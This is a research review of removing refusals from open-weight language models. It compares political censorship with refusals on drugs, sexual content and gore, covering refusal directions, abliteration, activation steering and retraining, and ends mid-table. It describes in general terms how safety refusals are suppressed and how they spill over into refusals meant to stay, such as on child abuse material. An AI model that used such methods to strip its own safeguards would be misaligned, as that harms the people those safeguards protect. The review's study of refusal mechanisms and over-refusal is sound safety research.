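# Removing refusals on drugs, sexual content and gruesome topics: whether it is less clean than on politics, and what goes wrong

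## What refusal removal is, and what counts as clean

A large language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, predicting at each step what is likely to come next. Developers train most publicly available models to decline some requests, such as requests for instructions for building a weapon or for sexual writing about children. A refusal is a response that declines a request, and refusal removal is any change to a model meant to stop it refusing.

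There are reasons to expect refusal removal to work more cleanly on political topics than on illicit drugs, sexually explicit material and gruesome violence, but no published experiment seems to have compared the two on one model with one method. Testing this requires a definition of "cleanly", which in turn requires some background on where refusals come from.

### How a model comes to refuse

A model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that set how strongly its parts act on one another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two main stages in which developers set these numbers. During pretraining, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text and other content over weeks or months. This produces a base model with a broad stock of information. In post-training, the developer refines this base model by giving it examples to imitate (supervised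 fine-tuning) or by rewarding some outputs and penalising others (reinforcement learning).

Refusals come largely from post-training. In the simplest recipe the developer takes ordinary requests with good answers, mixes in toxic requests with polite refusals, and adjusts the weights to minimise the average of

−Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where x is the request, yₜ is the t-th piece of the reply the developer wants, and π is the probability the model gives that piece after the request and everything before it. Nothing in the formula separates a refusal from a soup recipe; both are replies to imitate. Not much imitation is needed, either. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), drawing on earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues, puts the share of refusal examples that is often sufficient at about 5%, for safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts.

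The way a model is trained to refuse affects how it computes a refusal. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three ways of training refusal on three models of around eight or nine billion weights. Training on written-out reasoning about why a request is unsafe produced a distinct kind of internal computation in all three models. None of the methods achieved all the researchers' aims, which were refusal that does not depend on a few fragile components, no loss of general ability, and behaviour that small edits can correct. So two models may refuse the same request in the same words through different internal computations, and a change that works cleanly on one may not on the other.

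Refusals often use stock phrases. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), 72% of the 144 bare refusals from OpenAI's GPT-4o were identical. Newer models vary their wording more and give reasons. Some developers have also moved away from flat refusals. According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI trained its o3 model to refuse but trained GPT-5 Thinking on "safe completions", which focus on making the model's output safe. A model trained this way can withhold information without refusing.

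Outsiders can change all this only if they have the model's weights. Anyone can download and change the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama models or Alibaba's Qwen models. The developer of a closed model can monitor how people use it and put filters around it. With an open-weight model, users can trivially turn such filters off and tamper with the model as they like, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The developer also can't take back a release. Hosting sites can delete their copies, but the *International AI Safety Report* notes that determined people can still find others.

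### The refusal direction

While a model processes a text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If the points for one group of texts tend to fall in one region and the points for a second group in another, the direction from the middle of one region to the middle of the other separates the groups.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for such a line between harmful and harmless instructions. In each of the 13 open-weight chat models they studied, which had between 1.8 and 72 billion weights, they found one direction that seemed to control refusal. When they suppressed it, the models stopped refusing most harmful requests. When they added it to harmless requests, the models refused those too. For example, a Gemma model refused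 to list three health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

Someone who has a model's weights generally removes its refusals either by training it further on compliant answers or by changing its weights or activations so that the pattern behind refusals no longer takes effect. Editing the weights without further training is usually called abliteration.

The 2024 result is now more history than current knowledge. Arditi and colleagues described it as closer to an existence proof than a careful study, and conceded that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, have since found different directions for different kinds of refusal. But the early finding set the standard by which people judge removal, because Arditi and colleagues claimed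 that their method removed refusals and left everything else intact.

### Four tests of clean removal

That claim has several parts, and a model can pass on one and fail on another. Removal is clean if it passes all of these:

1. The targeted refusals stop.
2. The answers that take their place are coherent, relevant and correct.
3. The refusals that the person making the change meant to keep are still there.
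4. Behaviour that has nothing to do with refusing stays as it was.

Most published figures come from the first test, since it is the easiest to run. A researcher searches the replies for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI" and counts the replies that contain none of them. Arditi and colleagues used this method and warned that it does not measure whether a reply makes sense.

The second test needs someone who knows the right answer. *HRIPBench* (Wang, Diao and colleagues, 2025) scored eleven ordinary models separately on how often they answered and how often they were right. It used 2,160 questions of the sort that people who use drugs ask, with correct answers taken from harm-reduction sources (advice meant to make drug use less dangerous, without demanding that people stop). On the yes-or-no questions about safety, GPT-4.1 and a medical model called OpenBio-70B both answered 100% of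 the time, but GPT-4.1 got 88% right and OpenBio-70B got 59%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Neither model had had its refusals removed, so removal did not cause the gap, but the result shows that a model can answer every question and still get many of them wrong.

The third test matters only if the person making the change wants to keep some refusals, for example if they want a model to discuss heroin overdoses but still refuse to sexualise children. Some refusals have no connection with harm. Joad and colleagues include refusals of requests that are too incomplete to answer, are beyond a model's abilities, or treat the model as if it had a body. Hardly anyone would want to lose these, since a model that says an attachment is missing is better than one that invents its contents.

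Some evidence suggests that refusals with different purposes interfere with one another during training. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports training models to refuse both harmful questions and questions they lacked the knowledge to answer. Teaching the safety refusals first substantially reduced the models' general ability and their correct answers, while the reverse order preserved both. The experiment added refusals rather than removing them, so it is only suggestive, but it gives some reason to check the third and fourth tests rather than assume a model passes them.

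For the fourth test, Arditi and colleagues ran standard benchmarks before and after the change. On MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects, Llama-3 70B went from 79.9% to 79.8%. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, it fell slightly, from 61.8% to 59.5%, and scores fell consistently across the models they altered. The researchers suggested that TruthfulQA's questions on stereotypes and conspiracy theories are close to topics that models refuse, so it does not purely test unrelated behaviour.

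### A worked count

An example with invented numbers shows what happens if one stops at the first test. Suppose a model used to refuse 100 requests about politics and 100 about drugs. Someone removes its refusals and sends it the same 200 requests again. Reviewers then sort the replies, and each row of the table counts only replies that also passed the test in the row above.

| | Politics | Drugs |
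|---|---|---|
| Formerly refused requests | 100 | 100 |
| Answered | 95 | 95 |
| Also coherent and relevant | 93 | 85 |
| Also correct | 86 | 58 |
| Also safe to act on | 85 | 41 |

The remaining refusal rate is 5% for both subjects, but the model gives 85 usable answers on politics and 41 on drugs (last row), so the refusal rate alone is not enough to compare the two removals. False answers account for the largest part of that gap, though less than half of it. Of the drug replies, 27 read well but are wrong, compared with 7 of the political ones. Another 17 drug replies are accurate but leave out something that makes them unsafe. For example, a reply might give the correct dose without mentioning that a common medicine makes it lethal.

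Even a real table like this one would not show that removing refusals caused the errors, because the model might have been just as wrong about drugs before the change. HRIPBench found plenty of errors in unaltered models. A fair comparison would need a set of drug questions that the model answered both before and after the change, to measure how much of the error was already there. It would need the same for politics, where the correct answer to some questions is harder to settle and a fluent restatement of a government's position could pass as an answer.

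### Censorship and safety refusals

A government's position can shape what a model declines to answer as well as what it asserts. Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, treat censorship as a subset of refusal. By their definitions, a model censors when it declines because a subject is politically sensitive, and makes a safety refusal when it declines because the answer could do harm. They call an open refusal on political grounds hard censorship. They did not measure soft censorship, which covers slanted framing, omission and rewritten history.

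Both kinds of refusal can use the same words. To tell them apart, Yadav and colleagues assembled 3,600 politically sensitive prompts. Half came from tweets that X had removed or withheld in five countries, and half from prompts sensitive in China, which they rewrote for other national settings. They then reduced each prompt to its topics and asked the model only whether it could answer questions about those topics. Because naming a topic is not a harmful request, they counted any remaining refusal as censorship.

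Most refusals disappeared. GPT-4o refused 37.4% of the original prompts and 7% of the stripped-down ones, and Qwen 2.5 32B went from 38.7% to 4.8%. A version of Llama 70B that DeepSeek had trained on output from its R1 model kept a larger share of its refusals, going from 25.8% to 11.8%. On this measure, much of what looks like political censorship is a reaction to how a request is put, and a smaller part is a reaction to the topic itself. The measure probably undercounts refusals, since a model can say it is happy to discuss a subject and then evade every question about it.

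Yadav and colleagues put too much weight on one of their results. They name Llama 3.1 8B as a model that actively censors, with a rate of 26.7% on the stripped-down prompts. But their formula leaves out irrelevant or nonsensical replies, which they classed as failures and which made up 87% of that model's replies. The model openly refused 3.5% of all the prompts. Their second experiment is better evidence that the model is sensitive to politics. When they erased the information that marks a prompt as political from the model's activations, its refusal rate on the original prompts dropped from 63% to 15%.

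Ending open refusals can leave soft censorship in place. *Refusal Steering* (2025) gives examples from Chinese models that answer sensitive political questions by changing the subject, giving a selective account or repeating an official narrative. An answer that avoids a request without openly refusing it is a deflection. If the first test only searches for apologies, a model that deflects where it once refused will pass it but fail the second test.

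Removing censorship has a clear goal, which is to give a user who asks about a banned protest, for example, the accurate and complete answer they would want from any reference work. The suppressed material is often public record. Removing safety refusals has no such shared goal, because the refused requests have little in common beyond their subject.

### Unlike requests under one label

A person who asks how to recognise an overdose wants ordinary public-health information. *Harm Reduction Issues*, a web page for people who use drugs and those who provide services to them, openly offers such safer-use advice to reduce overdoses, HIV and hepatitis C. A request for instructions on manufacturing a drug has a different purpose but may use many of the same words. Wang and colleagues warn that the guardrails of commercial models may tend towards prohibition and so block both kinds of request.

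Withholding the answer can do harm too. *IatroBench* (2026) scores medical replies from 0 to 4 for the harm of what they leave out. On one of its harm-reduction scenarios GPT-5.2 received the full 4, while four of the other five models received 1. (These are thin data: for 42 of the 60 scenarios each score rests on a single reply.)

"Safe" also means different things for the two kinds of drug request. A correct answer to the overdose question is the safe one, and a mistake could kill the person asking. A correct answer to the manufacturing question may harm people outside the conversation, and a mistake could also injure the person who follows it. A single score for "drugs" would average over these two cases.

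Sexual material divides even more sharply. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's rulebook for how its models should behave, sorts content into tiers, which the blogger thezvi summarises in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. Sexual content involving minors is prohibited outright, even when a user supplies the text and asks only for a rewrite. Erotica and gore are "sensitive" and permissible in appropriate contexts. Restricted materials such as hazardous information, presumably including instructions for making drugs, fall between these two tiers. OpenAI's earlier position ruled out all sexual content, as Wilkins recounts in *OpenAI Says It Will Move to Allow Smut*. The rulebook describes what OpenAI is aiming for, and the company acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully follow it. It does show that a leading developer puts a love scene between adults and abuse material at opposite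 ends of its scale. For anyone who wanted only the love scene, a removal that ended refusals on both would be a success by the first test and a serious failure by the third.

In texts about violence, gruesomeness is not a reliable sign of harm. A surgeon's notes on a blast injury and an honest history of a massacre are gruesome but not harmful, while incitement to attack a neighbouring village may not mention blood at all. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* lists, among its prompts on violent crimes, a request for software to direct armed drones against a crowded city, which reads like an engineering brief. A model that refuses based on shocking vocabulary will wrongly refuse the first two and answer the last two. Someone who removes that model's refusals on "gore" may find that they never covered the drone request.

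Political requests are also mixed, though less so. Arditi and colleagues, for example, include a request for a defamatory article claiming that a US president is addicted to heroin. It would fit under politics, drugs or defamation, and refusing to write it is not censorship.

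## The comparison case: removing refusals on political topics

Chinese politics is a convenient subject for testing refusal removal. Several of the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies, and those models often refuse to discuss events such as the 1989 crackdown on protesters in Tiananmen Square. Once the refusals are removed, anyone can check the models' answers against published histories.

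*Refusal Steering*, a paper from the company Multiverse Computing, chose politics for another reason. The topic allowed it to study refusals without the severe safety risks of subjects such as violence or illegal activities. If researchers feel freer to experiment on politics and publish what they find, some of the good record on politics, compared with drugs, sex and gore, may come from the care and number of the attempts rather than from anything about the topic.

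### A large model that kept its other refusals

Their main test model was Qwen3-Next-80B, an Alibaba model with 80 billion weights that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They changed its activations as it wrote and left its weights alone. They tested it on 340 sensitive questions about Chinese politics and on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 requests for help with fraud, disinformation and other harms that they thought every model should refuse.

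Because a search for apologies misses deflections, the researchers used a judge model, which is a model that labels another model's responses, and told it to count evasions and official narratives as refusals. For each question x it labelled several answers, giving z = 1 to a refusal and z = −1 to anything else, and the researchers combined the labels into a score:

c(x) = Σ wₖ zₖ

Here wₖ is the weight of the k-th answer. Answers that the model was more likely to give get larger weights, and the weights add up to 1. A question counts as refused if its score is above zero. For example, if three of a question's five equally weighted answers were refusals, its score would be 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

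The table shows results for this model and two Qwen models with four billion weights each, only one of which writes out its reasoning. Each cell gives the percentage before and then after the change.

| | 80B | 4B, reasoning | 4B, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political questions refused | 92.4 → 23.8 | 81.5 → 34.7 | 89.1 → 32.7 |
| Harmful requests refused (JailbreakBench) | 99 → 99 | 98 → 78 | 99 → 55 |
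| School mathematics | 96.7 → 96.1 | 95.0 → 95.1 | 93.4 → 93.6 |
| Programming | 95.7 → 93.9 | 87.2 → 86.6 | 73.8 → 73.2 |
| Following instructions | 88.5 → 88.5 | 85.8 → 88.0 | 83.9 → 83.4 |
| Engineering questions | 76.9 → 67.7 | 66.8 → 66.2 | 61.6 → 61.2 |
| Health questions | 75.1 → 75.3 | 67.1 → 67.5 | 67.2 → 66.1 |
| Philosophy questions | 73.0 → 69.5 | 55.3 → 57.1 | 58.7 → 59.3 |

The large model lost about three quarters of its political refusals and still refused 99 of the 100 harmful requests. This is the best evidence that it is possible to remove political refusals without removing safety refusals.

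The researchers describe the political refusals as fully removed, even though the model still refused 23.8% of the 340 questions. That is below their target of 30–40%, which they set because some of the questions involve incitement to insurrection or activities that carry severe legal penalties. If 30% of the questions deserved a refusal, the model answered about 20 that it should have declined.

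The large model also lost general ability in one area, engineering, where its score fell by nine points, a net loss of about one correct answer in eight. By contrast, the small models' general scores barely moved, but they lost many of their safety refusals. So all three models got substantially worse in some way.

The topic alone also cannot explain the 99% safety score. The researchers tried eight variants of their method on the large model, and four brought political refusals below 35%. In three of those four, the share of harmful requests the model refused fell to between 81% and 84%. The topic and model were the same, so the difference must come from the method and the examples used to set it up.

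The researchers also ran the method in reverse, to make the large model refuse political questions. They raised its refusals on world politics from 25% to 72% with only a modest increase in refusals of ordinary requests. When they pushed for 100%, it refused most ordinary requests too, so the pattern they had found in the activations was not purely political.

### Whether the new answers were true

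*Refusal Steering* did not measure whether the new answers were correct. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) measured this for four smaller open-weight models: Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, GLM-4-9B from the Chinese company Zhipu, a DeepSeek model with seven billion weights, and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini. Frank compared each model's activations on 24 sensitive questions about Chinese politics with those on 24 matched questions about other subjects. Frank then suppressed the direction that separated the two groups and had people classify the answers.

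Frank reports that three of the four models then produced accurate answers. This is somewhat generous, because those three had given plenty of accurate answers already. The table shows how human reviewers classified 32 replies before the change and 32 after it, for GLM, DeepSeek and Phi together. (The reviewers put one of the earlier replies in none of these categories.)

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
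| Accurate | 15 | 17 |
| Partly accurate | 5 | 7 |
| Evasive, in line with the state | 6 | 4 |
| Made up or meaningless | 5 | 4 |

A shift of two replies is too small to mean much. There were also few refusals to remove. Before the change, GLM refused about 10% of the political questions, Phi 6% and DeepSeek 4%. The experiment shows that the intervention did no visible damage to these models' answers, but it is weak evidence that removing refusals yields truthful answers.

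Qwen3-8B initially refused more of the questions, about 24%, and did much worse after the change. It stopped refusing but wrote about the wrong events, describing Pearl Harbor when asked about Tiananmen, and Waterloo when asked about the Hundred Flowers campaign, in which Mao's government invited criticism in the 1950s. Frank reports that 72% of replies had a wrong event or a wrong date, but Frank's own breakdown of the 96 replies doesn't quite support this. It lists 39% with the wrong event and 20% with the wrong date, and these reach about 72% only with the 14% that lost the topic altogether. Another 19% were garbled, and 1% were accurate.

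Some of this damage may come from intervening too strongly, since the 96 replies cover a range of strengths and Frank notes that the model became less coherent at the highest ones. But Frank's main explanation is that the pattern marking a question as sensitive also carries information about its subject, so suppressing "this is about Tiananmen" also suppresses the facts that Tiananmen is in China and that the protests took place in 1989. When Frank instead suppressed the direction behind safety refusals in the same model, Qwen3-8B, none of 48 replies to political questions described the wrong event, which fits this explanation. However, 35% of those replies were still refusals, and none was fully accurate.

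Frank treats Qwen3-8B as the exception among the four models. It was also the only one with many political refusals to remove, so it may be a better guide than the other three to the effects of removing them, though one model is not enough to tell.

### A narrow target

Political refusals may be easier to remove partly because there are few of them. Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, put 120 questions to Qwen3-8B, eight in each of 15 categories of Chinese politics. The model refused all eight questions about Tiananmen, one of the eight about Falun Gong (a spiritual movement banned in China), and none of the other 104. Judge models classed all its answers on Hong Kong, the one-child policy and the origins of COVID-19 as factual, and its answers on Tibet as half factual and half slanted. As Frank increased the strength of an intervention, refusals on Tiananmen fell steadily from 100%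 to 0%.

This result is clean by the simplest measure, but it covers only one event, and Frank's other paper shows that it extends poorly. A direction computed from Tiananmen questions alone ended the Tiananmen refusals, but one computed from eight political topics together lowered Qwen3-8B's refusal rate only from 23.6% to about 18%.

The count of nine refusals in 120 is also less reliable than it looks. In a separate run on 120 political questions, an automated check again found nine refusals, but two human reviewers, working independently, marked 22 and 44. Eight questions per category is a small sample, too. In a survey by Frank that compared how often models censored Chinese topics and similar Western ones, the gap for the model Kimi K2 fell from 88 percentage points with eight questions of each kind to 9 with 32.

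*R1dacted* (2025) collected 10,030 prompts that DeepSeek's R1 model censored and gave them to V3, a general-purpose model that DeepSeek used in training R1. V3 censored only about 13% of them. Since V3 is closely related to R1 but lacks most of its censorship, that censorship is probably a fairly superficial addition to R1, which would make it a good candidate for clean removal.

What triggers a refusal may also matter. Frank wrote questions at four levels of intensity, from neutral to provocative. Chinese models that refused did so even when asked plainly what happened at Tiananmen Square. Microsoft's Phi-4 answered the plain question and refused only hostile versions, such as one that calls Xi Jinping an authoritarian dictator. Frank takes refusal based on topic as a sign of censorship, and refusal that increases with intensity as a sign of safety training.

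If this is right, it is one reason to expect more trouble with drugs or violence. A refusal tied to a topic can in principle be switched off for that topic, but one that depends on how harmful a request seems isn't confined to a topic. However, the evidence for graded refusal here comes from one Microsoft model answering political questions, and requests about drugs may not work the same way.

Newer Chinese models refuse questions about 1989 and also many requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity in China. For *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote 216 requests for such help and gave them to ten models, four of them Chinese (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6). Each request came in three versions that differed only in the names of the cities and the government. The Chinese models refused 86.1% of requests set in China, 24.0%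 of those set in a foreign democracy and 28.5% of those set in an invented place. Kimi, for example, gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but when the city was Chinese it refused and pointed the user to official channels. American models showed the same pattern more weakly, refusing 22.9% of requests set in China and none of those set in a foreign democracy.

The Chinese models also refused requests to organise people more often than requests to express an opinion (59.7% versus 32.6%). This held even for organising in support of the government, where they refused 53.7% of requests.

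These requests are harder cases for removal than questions about history. No reference work contains the correct answer to "help me organise a petition in Beijing", and a good answer has to take account of what might happen to the person who follows it, as with questions about drug use. If a removal restores the facts about Tiananmen, we can't infer much from that about how the model would handle these requests.

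### Propaganda and deflection

Some recent Chinese models hardly refuse political questions. Frank gave four Qwen models 16 accusatory or provocative questions in Chinese. Qwen2.5-7B, from September 2024, refused 6% of them, and Qwen3-8B, from April 2025, refused 25%. Two Qwen3.5 models from February 2026 refused none. A judge model scored the other answers from 1 (neutral) to 5 (pure state propaganda). Qwen2.5-7B averaged 4.33, Qwen3-8B averaged 4.83, and both Qwen3.5 models averaged 5.00. There would be almost no political refusals to remove from Qwen3.5, and the model would still repeat the official account.

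The scores are only useful for ranking models. Frank did not check the perfect fives against human ratings, and in a separate test the same judge labelled 43 of 96 answers as state-aligned evasion, while a human reviewer agreed on only 14. The figure of 23.8% remaining refusals in *Refusal Steering* also comes from a judge model, though a different one, so it may have a similar error.

Liu and colleagues found that how models avoid answering depends on the language of the request. When they repeated their experiment in Chinese, 23.0% of the Chinese models' political answers were deflections, compared with 2.2% in English. In these deflections, the models sent the user to official channels or hedged so heavily that they gave no real help. Counting refusals in English would miss most of this behavior.

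Frank found differences between the languages too. GLM-Z1, another Zhipu model, gave detailed and accurate answers to all 32 questions in English, including provocative ones about Tiananmen. In Chinese it refused questions about Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong. Reviewers also read 32 Chinese replies from each of four models and found propaganda in 94% of those from Qwen2.5-7B, while 88% of those from GLM-4-9B were accurate. The two models are similar in size and both come from Chinese companies, so the country of origin is a poor guide to what removal has to deal with. (The comparison of languages is a little uneven. The English set included neutral questions, and the Chinese set had only the sharper ones.)

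Some of what these models leave out of their answers appears in their written reasoning. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compares DeepSeek-R1's reasoning with its final answers on the 99 topics that have the most censored articles in the CDT dataset. On nearly all of them, the reasoning contained more of the prompt's sensitive keywords than the answer did. This is encouraging for removing refusals, because the model already produces the relevant material and only has to include it in the answer.

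Refusal and propaganda can also occur in the same reply. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) sorts models' slanted descriptions of pictures into euphemism, deflection and open endorsement of the state's position. One of its examples is a refusal that also endorses the state's position. Removing the refusal could leave that endorsement in place.

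All these figures describe models as their developers released them. There is much less evidence about what remains after refusals are removed. In Frank's group of three models, evasive replies fell from six in 32 to four in 32, but Frank ran that test on English questions, where deflection seems to be less common. In *Refusal Steering*, the judge counted deflections and official narratives as refusals, so the fall in refusals from 92.4% to 23.8% should include a large fall in both. This counts in favour of the method, although the paper does not report how the remaining 23.8% divides between open refusal and evasion.

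### A refusal that came back

Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, retrained DeepSeek-R1 instead of changing its activations, and called the result R1-1776. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, the company identified about 300 censored subjects and gathered 40,000 user prompts in several languages that had triggered censored responses. It said finding accurate, well-reasoned answers to train on was one of the hardest parts, but did not disclose where it got them.

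Perplexity promises "unbiased, accurate, and factual information" from its model *R1 1776*. It tested the model on more than 1,000 examples in several languages, using human annotators and judge models to look for evasive or sanitised answers. It also reports that the model kept its reasoning ability. Checking for evasion is a much better test than searching for apologies, but Perplexity was testing its own product.

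*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025), an outside audit by Rager, Wendler and colleagues, found a version of R1-1776 that still refused. Operators often store a model's weights less precisely to save memory, which is called quantisation. The paper compares a 70-billion-weight R1-1776 in 16-bit form with the same model in 8-bit form. When asked to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, the 16-bit model described the protests and the crackdown, while the 8-bit model apologised and said it could not answer. The 8-bit model's reasoning section was empty. The paper reports that refusals by DeepSeek-R1-70B, which Perplexity had not retrained, also end the reasoning as soon as it starts.

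For a time, the 8-bit version was also the one Perplexity offered developers through its public service, so its customers could encounter the refusals that the company had advertised as removed.

The audit does not establish why the refusals came back. Retraining may have changed the relevant weights only slightly, and rounding them may have cancelled part of that change. If so, retraining had not fully removed the old behaviour, and other small alterations might also bring it back. This explanation is not specific to politics, so removing refusals on drugs or sexual content could fail in the same way. For any topic, it is sensible to repeat the tests on the exact version that people will use.

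### How clean the political case is

Politics is at best a moderately clean case. The result on the 80-billion-weight Qwen model shows that it is possible to remove most political refusals from a large model without losing its safety refusals. But this result comes from one model and the best of eight variants, nobody checked whether the answers were true, and the model got worse at engineering. When Frank checked answers, the model with the most refusals to remove mostly produced falsehoods and nonsense.

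Politics seems to have an advantage mainly because of the kind of question asked. The best-known refusals concern a small number of historical events, and the facts about them are public. A mistake about the events of 1989 is also much less likely to injure the reader than a mistake about a drug dose. These are good reasons to expect usable answers more often on politics, but they have little to do with how precise the removal is. They also apply much less to requests for help organising people.

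Results also vary widely within politics. After their political refusals were removed, the Qwen models in *Refusal Steering* refused 55% to 99% of harmful requests, depending on the model and the variant. In Frank's experiment, made-up or meaningless replies ranged from an eighth of the total in the group of three models to about nine tenths in Qwen3-8B, counting garbled ones. A single bad result on drugs or gore could easily fall within these ranges, so it would not show that those topics are harder unless someone had run the same method on the same model for politics.

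## Whether refusals on different subjects can be separated

The two small Qwen models in *Refusal Steering* lost many of their safety refusals along with their political ones. Spillover of this kind is the basis of the main argument for expecting worse results on drugs, sexual content and gore. The argument has four steps:

1. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests on many subjects at once.
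2. The refusals that result share much of their internal machinery.
3. So anyone who removes refusals on one of these subjects, such as adult fiction, will also remove refusals on others, such as child abuse material.
4. Political refusals are a narrower addition, so it is possible to remove them and leave the rest alone.

If this is right, removing refusals on the harmful subjects will tend to fail the third test of clean removal, which is whether the refusals someone meant to keep remain. The evidence that refusals on these subjects share a mechanism is fairly good. But nobody seems to have tested whether removing refusals on adult fiction also removes them on abuse material, and the evidence that political refusals are separate is mixed.

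### Refusals across many subjects

Models refuse harmful requests on a wide range of subjects. SorryBench, a public set of requests that a model should refuse, covers 44 categories. In *One Pass to Break Them All*, a report from the security company Alice, Orr (2026) tested five open-weight models with 110 direct requests covering six kinds of harm, from phishing to chemical weapons. The models refused 94.2% of the requests.

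The strength and style of refusals vary with the subject. *DUAL-Bench* (2025) found that models that take both pictures and text refused most strongly on child sexual exploitation and on suicide and self-harm, and noticeably less strongly on violent crime and sex crimes. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, refusals of sexual and violent requests were similar enough in style to form one group, while refusals about suicide were more sympathetic and formed another.

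In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) found that an unmodified Gemma-4-31B answered 37% of sexual requests, 42% of requests about illegal goods and drugs, and 52% of requests about violence and weapons. These figures are high because Karne worded the requests indirectly and counted a request as answered if any of eight attempts succeeded. With the original wording, the model answered 9.3% of all the requests. Only 46 requests were sexual, so the gap between those and the requests about illegal goods and drugs could easily be due to chance.

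A model could refuse at different rates on different subjects even if a single mechanism produced all its refusals, because that mechanism would trigger more often on subjects where the model classifies requests as more harmful.

### How similar the refusal directions are

Joad and colleagues looked for shared machinery by comparing refusal directions. They assembled 11 sets of requests. Six involve safety or content rules, four involve requests that a model can't sensibly answer, and one comes from a test of over-cautious refusals. For each set they computed the direction that separates its requests from harmless ones in the activations of Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with nine billion weights. They then compared the directions in pairs, using a measure called cosine similarity:

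cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a and b are two directions, each a long list of numbers, and |a| and |b| are their lengths. Multiplying the lists number by number and adding up the products gives a · b. The formula gives 1 if the directions point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. A value of 0.5 means an angle of 60 degrees.

Typical values were between 0.4 and 0.6. Repeated samples from a single set gave directions with similarities of about 0.96 to 0.99, so the differences between sets are not just noise. The sets about harm were much closer to one another than to the sets of unanswerable requests:

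| | Crime | Inappropriate topics |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Crime | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Unqualified professional advice | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Requests that treat the model as a person | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Requests too incomplete to answer | 0.40 | 0.38 |

A similarity of 0.5 is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it looks, because Joad and colleagues compared nearly all the sets with the same pool of harmless requests. Suppose two sets and the harmless pool are three groups of texts, each equally far from the other two in the activation space. They form an equilateral triangle, so the lines from the harmless pool to the two sets are 60 degrees apart. The similarity would then be 0.5 even if the two kinds of refusal had nothing in common.

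The similarities among the four harm sets (the first four categories in the table) are 0.73 to 0.92, well above that level, so they are better evidence. All four sets come from SorryBench, so the similarity could partly reflect how its requests are written. But a safety set from another benchmark was just as close to them, at 0.81 to 0.89.

Joad and colleagues also checked whether the directions differed only because the requests were about different subjects. They sorted the requests into 18 subjects and found that every set included many of them. The largest subject, violence and weapons, made up only 12% of the requests, and politics and law appeared in all 11 sets. So subject matter does not explain the differences between the directions.

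Joad and colleagues also had a model rewrite requests to keep the subject but change the likely reason for refusing. They computed a new direction from the rewritten requests and pushed Gemma's activations along it while it answered 50 harmful requests. When the rewriting turned safety cases into requests beyond a model's abilities, the number of replies that cited the model's limits rose from 6 to 26. Three other kinds of rewriting had smaller effects of the intended kind, and two had none. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions mainly track the reason for a refusal.

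If a model refuses a drug request and a sexual request for the same reason, the two refusals probably depend on much of the same mechanism in the model. But none of the 11 sets contains only drug requests, only sexual requests or only political ones, so the experiment can't show how separate the refusals on those subjects are. Petrov (2026), in *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration*, compared harmful requests with harmless ones on the same subjects in one small model and found no direction that removed refusals, which suggests that subject and refusal are hard to separate.

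### What happens when someone suppresses one direction

Similar directions can have different effects, so Joad and colleagues also tested what happened when they added each one to Gemma. When added strongly enough, any one of the 11 directions made the model refuse at least 92% of harmful requests and at least 93% of harmless ones. The choice of direction mostly affected the wording. For example, with the direction from requests that treat the model as a person, Gemma answered a question about robbing an old lady by explaining that it is an AI and has no feelings. The similar refusal rates suggest a shared mechanism, but the test is crude because it makes the model refuse nearly everything. At lower strengths, the directions differed more in how many harmless requests the model refused.

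Suppressing a direction is closer to what people do when they remove refusals. Joad and colleagues suppressed a single safety direction in Gemma and tested the model on 47 requests from each set, all of which it had refused before. The table shows how many it still refused.

| Set | Still refused |
|---|---|
| Crime | 0% |
| Hate speech | 0% |
| Inappropriate topics | 0% |
| Unqualified professional advice | 6% |
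| Requests too incomplete to answer | 34% |
| Requests with no definite answer | 45% |
| Requests beyond the model's abilities | 45% |
| Requests that treat the model as a person | 45% |

The safety refusals collapsed together, as the argument predicts. Joad and colleagues stress that the other refusals partly survived, generally at rates of 30% to 50% across the three models they tested. They take this as a sign that refusal has several components.

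But Gemma also stopped refusing more than half of the requests in those other sets. This also fails the third test, and it shows that spillover can affect refusals that have nothing to do with harm.

The results for the other two models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B, are harder to interpret. Joad and colleagues reused the requests that Gemma had refused, so there is no figure for how many these models refused beforehand. Afterwards, Llama refused 11% of the incomplete requests and Qwen 15%, well below the usual range. Llama still refused 43% of the requests in one of the safety sets, so safety refusals did not collapse completely in every case.

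The results that seem to count most against the argument come from directions computed from a single category. If all safety refusals shared one mechanism, a direction from any safety category ought to end most of them. Here is the share of all refusals, across the 11 sets, that each direction ended:

| Direction computed from | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
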